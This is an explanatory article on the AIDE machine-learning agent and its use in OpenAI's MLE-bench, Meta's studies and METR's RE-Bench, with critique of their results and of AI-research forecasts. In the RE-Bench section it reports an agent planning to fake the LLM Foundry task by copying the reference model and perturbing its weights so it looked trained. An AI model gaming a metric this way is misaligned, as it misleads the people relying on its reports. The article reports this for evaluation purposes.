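# Zhengyao Jiang's AIDE in outside evaluations of AI doing machine learning research

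## What AIDE is and how it searches for better code

AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, is an open-source program that uses a large language model to do machine learning engineering. A user supplies a dataset and a goal. AIDE has the model write a Python script, runs it, records a score and prompts the model for another version, repeating these steps until the budget runs out. The startup Weco AI released it in April 2024. OpenAI, Meta and METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, have since used AIDE to measure how far language models can carry out machine learning research. Their results inform the debate about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems.

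Zhengyao Jiang, Weco's chief executive, founded the company with Yuxiang Wu, its chief technology officer. Jiang's field was reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. His doctorate at University College London dealt with methods that need few trials, according to AI Engineer's speaker biography, *Zhengyao Jiang*. AI Engineer also reports that Weco incorporated in 2023 and raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) formally described the algorithm in *AIDE*, ten months after the release. Weco's commercial product still runs on the same tree search, according to the company's *Overview*. Weco also offers researchers a free "reference build" in its code repository, *AIDE ML*.

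### Scaffolds and Kaggle

A language model on its own only produces text. To do engineering work, it needs a program that prompts it, runs its code and determines what it does next. Such a program is called a scaffold, and AIDE is one. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

Some scaffolds give the model tools for reading files and running commands, then let it choose each action. AIDE leaves the model far fewer choices. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of AI agents on machine learning tasks, describes AIDE as purpose-built for Kaggle competitions, and AIDE's original prompts address the model as a Kaggle grandmaster, the site's highest rank.

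Kaggle is a Google-owned website that hosts machine learning contests. Entrants get training data with the answers, test data without them, and a fixed metric. They submit predictions for the test data, and a leaderboard ranks them by score, with bronze, silver and gold medals for the top places. This suits an automated system because the goal is a single number and there are often more than a thousand human teams to compare against. Entrants cannot see the hidden test score while working, so AIDE guides its search with a validation score, which each script computes on a part of the training data that it holds back.

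### The algorithm

Jiang and colleagues treat the whole job as an optimisation problem. Let S be the space of possible solutions (Python scripts, in practice) and let h be a function that assigns each script a score. The aim is to find

s* = argmax h(s), over all s in S,

which is the script with the highest score. Where a lower number is better, as with prediction error, the comparison flips. They also require h to be "stateless": a script's score depends on the script alone and not on the steps that led to it. Any two scripts are then directly comparable, however far apart in the run they appeared. The requirement also limits what AIDE can work on, since a task has to come down to a piece of code and a number.

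Older automated machine learning (AutoML) tools also optimise a score, but they search among options that a person has defined in advance, such as a list of model types and ranges for their settings. AIDE searches over code itself, so a candidate solution can contain anything the language model can write.

AIDE stores every script in a tree. The root is an empty solution, each node below it is a script with its score, and each edge links a script to the one it came from. One pass through the loop goes like this:

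1. The language model receives the current base script and a summary of past attempts, and writes a new script.
2. AIDE runs the new script and obtains its score.
3. AIDE adds the script and score to the tree, under the base script.
4. A fixed rule selects the base script for the next pass.

After the last pass AIDE returns the script with the best score in the tree.

In step 2, the script prints its own validation result, and a second call to a language model reads the output and returns the score, along with a verdict on whether the run had a bug. The validation code is also written by a model. If that code splits the data carelessly, or the second call misreads the log, the resulting score still goes into the tree as if it were real.

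The model produces new scripts in one of three ways. In the Meta study *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) call each of these an operator, meaning a function that makes a new script from existing ones.

- **Draft** starts from the empty root. The model sketches a short plan and then writes a complete single-file program. The prompt calls for something fairly simple, with no tuning of settings and no combining of several models, and for an approach that differs from those already tried.
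- **Debug** starts from a script that failed. The model sees the code and the error output, and repairs the fault while keeping the general approach.
- **Improve** starts from a script that works. The model may make exactly one "atomic" change, for example a different optimiser or an added regularisation term (a penalty that discourages overfitting).

The one-change rule is ordinary experimental practice. If a new script has different features, a different architecture and a different learning rate, and the score rises, nobody can tell which change helped. With a single change, the difference in score between parent and child estimates the effect of that change, and the summary can include it for use in later attempts. The rule also makes AIDE bad at handling ideas that help only when two or three changes are made together.

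AIDE's search policy chooses which script to work on next. The policy is a few lines of conventional code, and the language model plays no part in the choice. It calls for new drafts until the tree holds a preset number, five by default. After that, it may pick a broken script to debug, if that script has not used up its allowance of consecutive repairs. Otherwise it picks the best-scoring working script to improve. According to *ConflictGuide* (2026), a study that used AIDE as a test bed, AIDE's settings include a 0.5 probability of trying a repair when one is available and a maximum debugging depth of 3. Toledo and colleagues set the probability to 1, to match OpenAI's runs, so that repairs always came first.

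AIDE uses a greedy search, which means it continues from the best script so far, except when it is writing its opening drafts or repairing a script. If none of the drafts work, it goes back to drafting.

### What goes into the prompt

Jiang and colleagues contrast AIDE with agents in the style of ReAct, a widely used design in which the scaffold appends every action and result to one growing transcript. The model reads the whole transcript before choosing each action. This is flexible, but the transcript eventually fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Chan and colleagues saw a version of this with MLAB, a general-purpose agent that kept opening files thousands of lines long until its context window was full.

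AIDE's prompt for improving a script contains the task description, the script's code and a summary of earlier attempts. The summary includes each attempt's main idea, its score and any useful hints about errors, but not the full logs. Prompts for drafting a new script also include a small preview of the data, such as column names and the number of rows.

AIDE's prompts still grow during a run, though more slowly than a ReAct-style agent's transcript. Toledo and colleagues describe the summary as a running record of all previous designs, scores and notes, which AIDE adds to every drafting and improving prompt. In later work from Weco, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from a pared-down AIDE whose prompts contained the full history of earlier candidates and their output, and those prompts also grew throughout a run. The more robust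 difference from a ReAct-style agent is probably the division of labour. In AIDE, ordinary code, rather than the model, keeps track of the best script, decides when to give up on one, and checks whether time remains.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical competition, entrants predict which customers will cancel a subscription and are scored on accuracy. The user asks AIDE for three drafts and sets it to repair broken scripts whenever it can.

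| Step | Operator | Base script | New script | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | none | A, a neural network | 0.78 |
| 2 | Draft | none | B, a linear model | crash |
| 3 | Draft | none | C, boosted decision trees | 0.81 |
| 4 | Debug | B | D | 0.80 |
| 5 | Improve | C | E | 0.83 |
| 6 | Improve | E | F | 0.82 |
| 7 | Improve | E | G | 0.81 |

Script B crashed because of a misspelled column name, and fixing it produces D, which scores 0.80. That is still below C's score, so the policy works on C instead, and adding one feature produces E, which scores 0.83. F and G both score lower than E, so after each of them the policy returns to E and requests a different change. If a later attempt reaches 0.84, the search will continue from that script, but it will also be descended from C.

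Suppose the neural network was the better idea. Rescaling its inputs would have raised A from 0.78 to 0.80, and then changing the optimiser would have raised it to 0.87. AIDE could have found this in two runs, but it uses them on F and G because A was never the best script when the policy chose. Even if AIDE had tried rescaling the inputs, the policy would still have preferred E, at 0.83, to the rescaled script, at 0.80.

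The drafting prompt makes this kind of miss more likely because it calls for simple first versions, and the policy then ranks whole approaches by those versions' scores. Boosted trees tend to do well on tabular data straight away, whereas a neural network often needs tuning first, but AIDE tunes whichever script already has the best score.

There is still a decent case for greedy search. Every node requires a full training run, so under a fixed time limit, each run spent on a weaker script leaves one fewer for the best script. If most improvements help regardless of the starting point, it makes sense to keep working on the best script. The initial drafts also add some variety. The default settings in Weco's repository are 20 steps and five drafts, so drafting takes up a quarter of the run.

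Real runs do narrow in the way the example suggests. Srikanth and colleagues plotted the first 60 nodes of their pared-down AIDE on a programming-contest task, and nearly every solution descended from one draft. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple greedy policy may get stuck at a local optimum, a script that no single change improves even though better scripts exist. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, also warn that choosing greedily by validation score can limit exploration, though they still built on AIDE and describe it as the base of most later agents for machine learning engineering. Meta's experiments suggest, however, that the operators limit performance more than the greedy rule does.

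### Weco's own Kaggle tests

Weco assembled 63 past Kaggle competitions and chose 16 of the easier ones, all on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) and mostly light enough to run without a graphics processor. In February 2024 it ran AIDE with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, submitted the predictions to Kaggle by hand, and recorded their leaderboard positions. For each competition, Jiang and colleagues calculated the share of human entrants that AIDE beat, then averaged the results. They did the same for three alternatives: H2O AutoML, a conventional AutoML tool; AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent; and a person working with ChatGPT.

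| System | Human entrants beaten, on average | Competitions above the human median |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo | 51.4% | 50% |
| Person using ChatGPT | 41.2% | 19% |
| H2O AutoML | 35.3% | 19% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 0% |

AIDE's results varied widely around the average. In a bike rental contest it placed 262nd of 3,243 teams, ahead of 92% of them, but in its worst competition it beat only 13%. Across the wider benchmark, most tasks cost under $1.50 in model fees, and the most expensive cost about $2.50.

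The comparison with the alternatives is weaker than the table suggests. H2O AutoML had 600 seconds to search. The person using ChatGPT stopped giving instructions once it produced a valid submission, so that row measures a first working answer rather than what a person could achieve with more time. AIDE is designed to keep searching after it finds a working answer. Some of its lead must come from this continued searching, and the test can't separate that effect from the effect of the tree search.

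Beating half of the entrants in these contests is also much easier than beating half of professional machine learning engineers. Eleven of the 16 contests come from Kaggle's Playground series, which exists largely for practice, and a leaderboard counts everyone who submitted anything.

On all 63 competitions, which add image classification and time-series prediction to the tabular tasks, AIDE beat 48.2% of entrants on average and finished above the median in 49.2% of contests. The figure barely drops on this broader set, which counts in AIDE's favour. These scores are estimates because Kaggle rarely publishes its test answers. Weco instead held out part of each competition's training data as a test set and checked where AIDE's score would have placed on the leaderboard.

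Jiang and colleagues name that substitution as a limit of their method, since a home-made test set may be easier or harder than Kaggle's and so shift the percentiles. They also worry about contamination, because GPT-4 Turbo may have seen discussions of these competitions, or winning solutions, in training. They found no significant correlation between AIDE's performance and how recent a competition was, which is mildly reassuring, but they concede that only entries in live competitions could settle the question. The results also depend on which competitions are chosen. On OpenAI's harder set, Chan and colleagues found that models from the time of AIDE's release passed the human median in only about 10% of competitions.

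## OpenAI's MLE-bench: AIDE on 75 Kaggle competitions

Chan and colleagues published MLE-bench on 10 October 2024. In this benchmark, an AI agent enters 75 past Kaggle competitions on its own, and its results are compared with those of the original human competitors. AIDE did best of the three scaffolds they tested. With o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, AIDE scored well enough for a medal in 16.9% of attempts.

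### How the benchmark works

OpenAI's engineers started from 5,673 finished competitions, dropped the community-run ones, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for tasks that resemble current machine learning engineering and that they could grade on their own computers. For each of the 75 they selected, they estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. The estimate was under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15. The 22 quickest make up MLE-bench Lite, a version of the test that is cheaper to run.

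Each attempt lasts up to 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. The agent receives the competition's description and data, and has to produce a file of predictions. It can check the file's format any number of times, but it never receives a test score. The predictions must come from a machine learning model that is separate from the agent, so a language model can't write down memorized answers. Agents may not look up other people's solutions.

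OpenAI then compares the hidden test score with Kaggle's final leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal rules. At least a bronze medal goes to the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 or more teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 40% in smaller ones. The main metric is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn any medal. A perfect score would require a medal in all 75 competitions, and only nine people had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions.

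The comparison with people is approximate. Like Weco, OpenAI often had to make new test sets from the public training data, though it checked that Kaggle's sample submissions scored about the same on the new sets as on the old. Agents also have newer tools than many of the original entrants had. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues warn against equating o1-preview's average of seven gold medals per run through the benchmark with the five that Kaggle requires to become a grandmaster.

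### OpenAI's changes to AIDE

OpenAI tested AIDE against MLAB and OpenHands, another general-purpose agent, and it adjusted all three beforehand. Its main changes to AIDE's code, prompts and settings were:

- A script that doesn't write a submission file counts as buggy, whatever its validation score, and AIDE takes the file into account when it picks its best script.
- The prompts put more stress on producing a valid submission file, and they state how much time and how many steps remain.
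- AIDE shortens long data previews, which could otherwise swamp the prompt.
- AIDE waits and retries when a model provider limits its requests.
- AIDE always repairs a broken script if it can, for up to 20 repairs in a row instead of the usual 3.

Without the submission-file rule, a script could report an excellent validation score but save no predictions, and the greedy search would keep improving a program that could never win a medal.

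OpenAI gave OpenHands less help than AIDE, providing access to the graphics processor and more disk space without changing its tools or behaviour. Some of AIDE's lead over OpenHands may come from OpenAI's tuning. MLAB received a tool for checking submissions, fuller error messages and a revised instruction to discourage it from finishing early.

### Results by scaffold and model

OpenAI compared the three scaffolds by running each with GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time. To compare models, it then also ran AIDE with o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

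| Scaffold | Model | Valid submission | Above human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI ran AIDE through the benchmark 16 times with o1-preview and 36 times with GPT-4o, but only three times for every other combination of agent and model. The gap between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is smaller than the standard error of Claude's score, so it is weak evidence that one model does better than the other.

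AIDE with o1-preview had a medal rate of 34.3% on the 22 low-complexity competitions, which are quicker to complete, and around 9% on the rest. All the agents often failed to make a valid submission. They ran commands that exhausted the machine's memory or disk, and they rarely accounted for how long their code would take to run.

Chan and colleagues say AIDE led because it was designed specifically for Kaggle and because it keeps asking the model for a better script until the 24 hours run out or the tree reaches 500 nodes. MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full time.

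The submission figures support the point about persistence. With GPT-4o, AIDE and OpenHands produced valid submissions at nearly the same rate, 54.9% and 52.0%, but about one in six of AIDE's valid submissions earned a medal, compared with one in twelve for OpenHands. One would expect this difference if AIDE kept improving its entries after OpenHands had quit.

It's less clear how much the tree contributed. OpenAI didn't test a simpler program that also kept working for 24 hours, such as one that repeatedly asked the model to improve its latest script. On tabular data, where Weco had first tested AIDE, GPT-4o had a medal rate of 18.8% with AIDE and 20.0% with OpenHands. AIDE did better on images, audio and signal processing, and worse on text classification. The figures for single categories are very noisy, though, because there were only three OpenHands runs.

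### Weco's claims against OpenAI's data

Jiang and colleagues write that AIDE with o1-preview won medals at nearly four times the rate of OpenHands. The arithmetic is right, but the OpenHands runs used GPT-4o, so the comparison changes the scaffold and the model at once. OpenAI's results allow a rough split:

16.9 / 4.4 ≈ 3.8

8.7 / 4.4 ≈ 2.0 (AIDE instead of OpenHands, both with GPT-4o)

16.9 / 8.7 ≈ 1.9 (o1-preview instead of GPT-4o, both with AIDE)

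The scaffold and the model each roughly doubled the medal rate, by factors of 2.0 and 1.9, for a combined factor of 3.8. Jiang and colleagues report the twofold gain for GPT-4o in their introduction. The description in Weco's code repository is more misleading, because it credits AIDE's tree search with the whole fourfold gain and doesn't mention the change of model.

Even the factor of two is uncertain, because OpenHands' 4.4% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Moving that score up or down by one standard error gives a ratio of 1.5 or 2.9. The split also assumes that o1-preview would have helped OpenHands as much as it helped AIDE, which OpenAI didn't test. Much of o1-preview's advantage over GPT-4o came from producing valid submissions about 1.5 times as often.

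Jiang and colleagues also compare o1-preview with and without AIDE on MLE-bench Lite. With AIDE, its medal rate rose from 7.6% to 36.4%, and its rate of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%. They don't say who ran this test, or what o1-preview had to work with when it ran without AIDE. The figures differ from OpenAI's published results, in which Chan and colleagues report no run of o1-preview without AIDE and a medal rate of 34.3% with it on the same 22 competitions, from 16 runs. All four percentages in Jiang and colleagues' comparison correspond to whole numbers out of 66, which suggests a separate test with three runs of each competition.

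The with-AIDE figure is plausible because it's close to OpenAI's. The baseline is harder to interpret. If "without AIDE" meant the model gave one answer and couldn't run the code and fix errors, almost any scaffold would have produced a large gain. We can't attribute the fivefold difference to tree search without knowing how the baseline was run.

AIDE beat the median entrant about half the time in Weco's results, but only about 10% of the time on MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to their harder competitions. Failed submissions also lower the figure, but they can't explain the whole gap, because even with the newer GPT-4o, only about 26% of AIDE's valid submissions beat the median.

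### More attempts, more time and more hardware

An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so OpenAI also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts earns a medal. Suppose the agent has made n attempts at a competition and c of them earned medals. The estimate for that competition is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all failed. The benchmark score is the average over all competitions.

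In an example with three competitions and four attempts at each, three attempts earn medals in the first competition, one in the second and none in the third. For k = 1, the estimates are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which average 33%. For k = 2, the first estimate rises to 1 because any pair of attempts must include a success, the second rises to 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, and the third stays at 0. The average is then 50%, and increasing k further can raise it to at most 67%.

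With o1-preview, AIDE's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. With GPT-4o, AIDE needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's rate with one. If AIDE with o1-preview had had a 16.9% chance in every competition, eight independent attempts would have produced a medal in about 77% of them. The actual rate was less than half that, so the medals must have been concentrated in competitions that suited the agent, while it had little or no chance in many others.

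Pass@k is also a lenient measure, because it uses the hidden test scores to identify successful attempts. A real entrant with eight candidate submissions would have to choose between them using validation scores.

Extra time helped less, raising the medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8% when OpenAI gave AIDE with GPT-4o 100 hours per competition and a limit of 5,000 nodes. AIDE won many of its medals in the first couple of hours. The medal count sometimes fell later in a run because AIDE replaced a medal-winning script with one that had a better validation score but did worse on the test.

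Six separate 24-hour attempts, 144 hours in total, reached 17.0%, so starting afresh looks like a better use of time than extending one run. Some of the difference arises because pass@k counts a success if any of the k attempts succeeds. The difference is also what one would expect from a greedy search that settles early on one approach.

The number of graphics processors made no clear difference. AIDE with GPT-4o had a medal rate of 9.1% with none, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the differences were within the margin of error. OpenAI's researchers read several logs from the runs with two processors and found no attempt to use the second. GPT-4o's medals apparently didn't depend on heavy training, which is a reason not to treat them as evidence of skill at large-scale deep learning.

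These experiments are expensive to repeat. One attempt at all 75 competitions takes 1,800 hours of GPU time, and with o1-preview, AIDE read 127.5 million tokens (word fragments) and wrote 15 million.

### Had the models seen the answers?

Contamination is as much a concern here as in Weco's tests. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could reproduce rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset of Titanic passengers after seeing the first few.

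Chan and colleagues first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. They calculated the average probability the model assigned to each successive token in the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. They found no correlation between familiarity and AIDE's performance.

They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, mentions of Kaggle and other clues. AIDE's medal rate with GPT-4o was 8.4% on the disguised versions and 8.5% on the originals. They also ran software that compares code against the top public notebooks for each competition, and found no plagiarism in any medal-winning submission.

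These tests make wholesale copying unlikely. They're less able to rule out help from general lessons learned in training, such as which kind of model usually wins an image contest, because disguising the competition's name doesn't hide that it involves images. The familiarity and rewriting tests used GPT-4o, so they don't cover o1-preview, which had the highest scores, or any later model.

### What OpenAI meant the benchmark to warn of

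OpenAI built MLE-bench partly to give early warning of automated AI research. Chan and colleagues argue that agents able to improve their own training code could improve the strongest AI models much faster than human researchers do. If that progress outpaced work on understanding and controlling the models, developers might build one capable of catastrophic harm. They expected that a model able to solve "a large fraction of MLE-bench" could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. They proposed using the benchmark to measure autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities.

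OpenAI's researchers also acknowledged that Kaggle competitions differ from AI research. A competition provides a clear problem, a clean dataset and a fixed metric, while in research, working these out is often a large part of the job. MLE-bench tests some of the everyday work, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly, but it doesn't test choosing what to work on.

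### MLE-bench in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI later used the benchmark in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *o1 system card* (2024) gives o1-preview a medal rate of 37% at ten attempts, 10 to 13 percentage points above the newer o1. The card doesn't name the scaffold for this test, although it names one for a separate software engineering test. AIDE is a reasonable guess because its 34.1% at eight attempts fits well with 37% at ten, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

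It's odd that a newer model did worse. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that o1's scores on many of the card's tests were implausibly low, that OpenAI had failed to draw out the model's abilities, and that much of the testing wasn't on the released o1. If so, the MLE-bench score is weak evidence of what o1 could do with a well-suited scaffold.

A year later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) used a subset of 30 competitions to help judge whether GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, could speed up AI development. OpenAI again doesn't name the scaffold. The model scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By then MLE-bench was one of four tests in this category. In the other three, models had to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's staff, replicate research papers and diagnose problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. These tasks cover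 some of what Kaggle competitions leave out. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach its threshold for "High" risk, which is the performance of a capable mid-career research engineer.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Chan and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard for MLE-bench. By April 2026 other scaffolds had left AIDE far behind.

| Scaffold | Model | Date of entry | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
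| AIDE | GPT-4o | October 2024 | 8.6% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | May 2025 | 22.4% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | September 2025 | 35.1% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 61.3% |
| Disarray | four models combined | February 2026 | 77.8% |

Disarray's developers disclosed that their agent used leaked test answers, which some of the benchmark's competitions contain. In one competition, where the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, a column in the data reveals the answer. OpenAI has listed four competitions with such leaks and plans to fix them in a second version. These four are worth about five percentage points, so Disarray would still lead without them.

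Better models explain much of the rise, but scaffolds still matter a good deal. R&D-Agent beat AIDE by about five percentage points with the same o1-preview model. Another scaffold, Famou-Agent, went from a medal rate of 43.6% in October 2025 to 59.6% in December, with both versions using Gemini 2.5 Pro for 24 hours. Some of that gain may come from adaptation to the benchmark, since the 75 competitions have been public throughout.

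These scores cast some doubt on OpenAI's expectation about "a large fraction of MLE-bench". GPT-5.2-Codex is one of the four models in Disarray, and two months earlier OpenAI had judged it below the level of a mid-career research engineer. The scores are compatible with that judgment, because a model could handle many open-ended tasks and still fall short of that level, and four models combined in a strong scaffold can do more than any one of them. But a high medal rate alone evidently wasn't enough for OpenAI to conclude that a model could do its researchers' work.

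All of AIDE's entries date from October 2024, so the leaderboard doesn't show how it would do with a current model. Meta later got higher scores from AIDE in its own test environment, even with the same models.

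## METR's comparison with human experts and its use in forecasts

In November 2024, six weeks after OpenAI published MLE-bench, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks. METR gave AI agents and human experts the same tasks, computers and time, which allows a more direct comparison than a Kaggle leaderboard. AIDE was one of the two agent scaffolds METR tested.

### The seven tasks

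METR wanted tasks on which anyone competent could make some progress quickly but nobody would reach the maximum score in a day. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, described the tasks in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

| Task | Goal | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | Speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code for a graphics processor | Running time |
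| Optimise LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what it does | Running time |
| Scaling-law experiment | Predict the best settings for a model from much smaller training runs | Loss (prediction error) |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations | Loss |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Loss |
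| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Train a small language model to answer questions better | Win rate |
| Rust code contests | Write a scaffold that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in the language Rust | Success rate |

Each task starts from a working solution, which scores 0. The task's author spent days on a reference solution, which scores 1. In between, the scale is roughly linear:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

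If the starting script takes 60 minutes and the reference version takes 30, a version that takes 45 scores 0.5. Early gains are easier than later ones, so a score of 0.6 is more than twice as impressive as 0.3. An exceptional solution can score above 1.

According to METR's later report *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, averaging 0.64. METR recruited them through its staff's professional networks, its own job applicants and graduate programmes, and matched them to tasks in their field. The agents were compared with experts who could use the internet and language models.

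### AIDE and Modular

Modular is METR's own simple scaffold, in which the model chooses one command at a time, as in ReAct. METR chose AIDE because it had done best in OpenAI's MLE-bench study, and changed it very little. AIDE limits the model to rewriting one Python file, while Modular lets it move freely between files and commands.

Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that o1-preview did much better with the AIDE scaffold than with Modular, while the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better with Modular. He suspected that o1-preview tended to answer questions rather than take actions, and that AIDE's fixed routine made up for this, but he warned that the difference could be due to chance.

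METR's experience with DeepSeek-V3 slightly supports his guess. METR found that this model also behaved more like a chatbot than an agent, and chose AIDE for the model's RE-Bench runs after AIDE beat Triframe, a more elaborate METR scaffold, in early trials. If AIDE mainly helps models that behave like chatbots, its advantage should shrink as models become better agents.

### How AIDE did against the experts

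In Weco's own, favourable account of the results, Jiang and colleagues write that AIDE with o1-preview outscored the experts on average within six hours because it could try ideas faster, and that the experts then caught up. AIDE did poorly on larger codebases and on tasks where a single improvement took several steps of interaction. On the Rust task, it tended to repeat local patches instead of finding new strategies.

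Jiang and colleagues attribute the experts' recovery to AIDE's greedy search, which can get stuck on one approach. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Parikh saw models get stuck in loops more generally and Modular doesn't use greedy search.

AIDE's best result was on the kernel task, where its solution with o1-preview was faster than any of the nine experts' solutions. Parikh confirmed that it had the top score. A METR colleague later made a better kernel by combining ideas from AIDE's and the human entries.

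Weco overstates the comparison when it says that no expert matched the kernel "within 64 hours". As Parikh explained to The Cognitive Revolution, METR asked people to work for only eight hours. Its 64-hour human score is the best of eight people's attempts.

### Single runs or the best of several?

METR's main results for agents also take the best of several runs. An eight-hour budget could mean sixteen half-hour runs or four two-hour runs. METR repeatedly drew sets of runs at random, took the best score in each set and averaged those scores. Claude did best with half-hour runs and o1-preview with two-hour runs. AIDE's lead at six hours therefore probably reflects the best of three separate two-hour searches, rather than one search that kept improving for six hours.

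This can make a large difference. Suppose an agent scores 0.6 in 30% of its runs and 0 in the rest. Its average for a single run is 0.18. The average for the best of four is

0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 0.46

The agent is no more capable in any one run, but its reported score is two and a half times as high.

Taking the best run is a legitimate way to use a time budget if the agent can see its true score and start again without penalty. RE-Bench, unlike MLE-bench, lets agents check their score as they work. Even so, METR later left the scaling-law task out of these comparisons because an agent could do well on it through lucky guesses.

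Parikh said that all the models did far better with sixteen fresh starts than with one eight-hour run. The agents evidently gained little from working longer on the same attempt, as OpenAI had also found on MLE-bench.

Even when judged by their best run, the agents ranked between about the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts at eight hours. With 64 hours, they scored about 0.6, close to an average expert's score in eight hours, but used eight times as much computing time.

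### Early evidence, or a test that suits machines?

People who expect AI research to be automated soon can point to the agents' speed and price. The agents often had a first solution running within minutes, while the experts made little progress in their first two hours. An eight-hour agent run cost $123 in model fees on average, compared with $855 to pay an expert, according to figures quoted by The Cognitive Revolution that exclude the cost of graphics processors. A company could run hundreds of these agents at once, and if just one found a faster kernel, every later training run would benefit.

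On this view, it doesn't matter that most runs fail or that agents work differently from people. Much of AI development involves improving a number, such as running time or training loss. METR also put little effort into adapting the scaffolds, so its results were more likely to understate what the models could do. In December 2024 Parikh said he wouldn't be very surprised if agents matched the experts over eight hours by the end of 2025.

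One reason for scepticism is that METR's tasks have clear metrics, return feedback quickly and can be restarted from scratch. Many research problems have no trustworthy score, and some actions are hard to undo, so an agent can't simply make sixteen attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had raised a similar concern about Kaggle, where someone else has already defined the problem.

Sceptics can also point out that the experts made faster progress than the agents after spending their first hours understanding the problem. METR's human scores beyond eight hours may be too low, because they come from different people starting afresh, and one person working for 64 hours would remember what had failed. Parikh also thought that the world's best engineers would beat METR's experts and that seven tasks were too few to represent the field.

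Another problem with clear metrics is that agents can exploit them. On the LLM Foundry task, one agent planned to skip the training it was supposed to speed up. It would copy the finished reference model and make small random changes to the weights so that the copy looked trained. A company relying on thousands of automated runs would need a reliable way to catch this.

The two views differ mainly on how much of AI research a company can turn into scored tasks, and also on whether the agents' trouble with longer work was temporary. Later models have handled longer work better, which supports those who expected rapid progress.

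### RE-Bench in METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure for longer work is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

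The data determine a and b. The probability is one half when log t = a/b, which gives the horizon.

For DeepSeek-V3, METR used 83 tasks, including all seven from RE-Bench, and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. The RE-Bench tasks had a disproportionate effect on this estimate because METR gave less weight to groups of similar tasks and had few other tasks that took people more than four hours.

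METR had to turn RE-Bench's graded scores into passes and failures to fit the curve. It set the pass mark at 0.8. The experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours, so a typical expert attempt would have failed. METR acknowledged that this mark was too high for some tasks.

AIDE played little part in these measurements. METR has mostly used Triframe for them, along with Modular and later ReAct. Time horizons are therefore based partly on RE-Bench's tasks, but not on AIDE's performance on them.

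METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and found a faster recent trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

### RE-Bench in the *AI 2027* forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used both measures in the timelines forecast that accompanied its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. One method extrapolated time horizons. The other estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, then added time for the gaps between that and a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. The gaps included handling more complex codebases and working without ready-made feedback, so the forecasters had allowed for part of the sceptical case. AIDE's only role in this method was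 to have produced some of the early RE-Bench scores.

The blogger titotal criticised the forecast in June 2025, arguing that its results depended too much on the forecasters' own assumptions and too little on the data. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, corrected some errors in response but still defended the overall approach.

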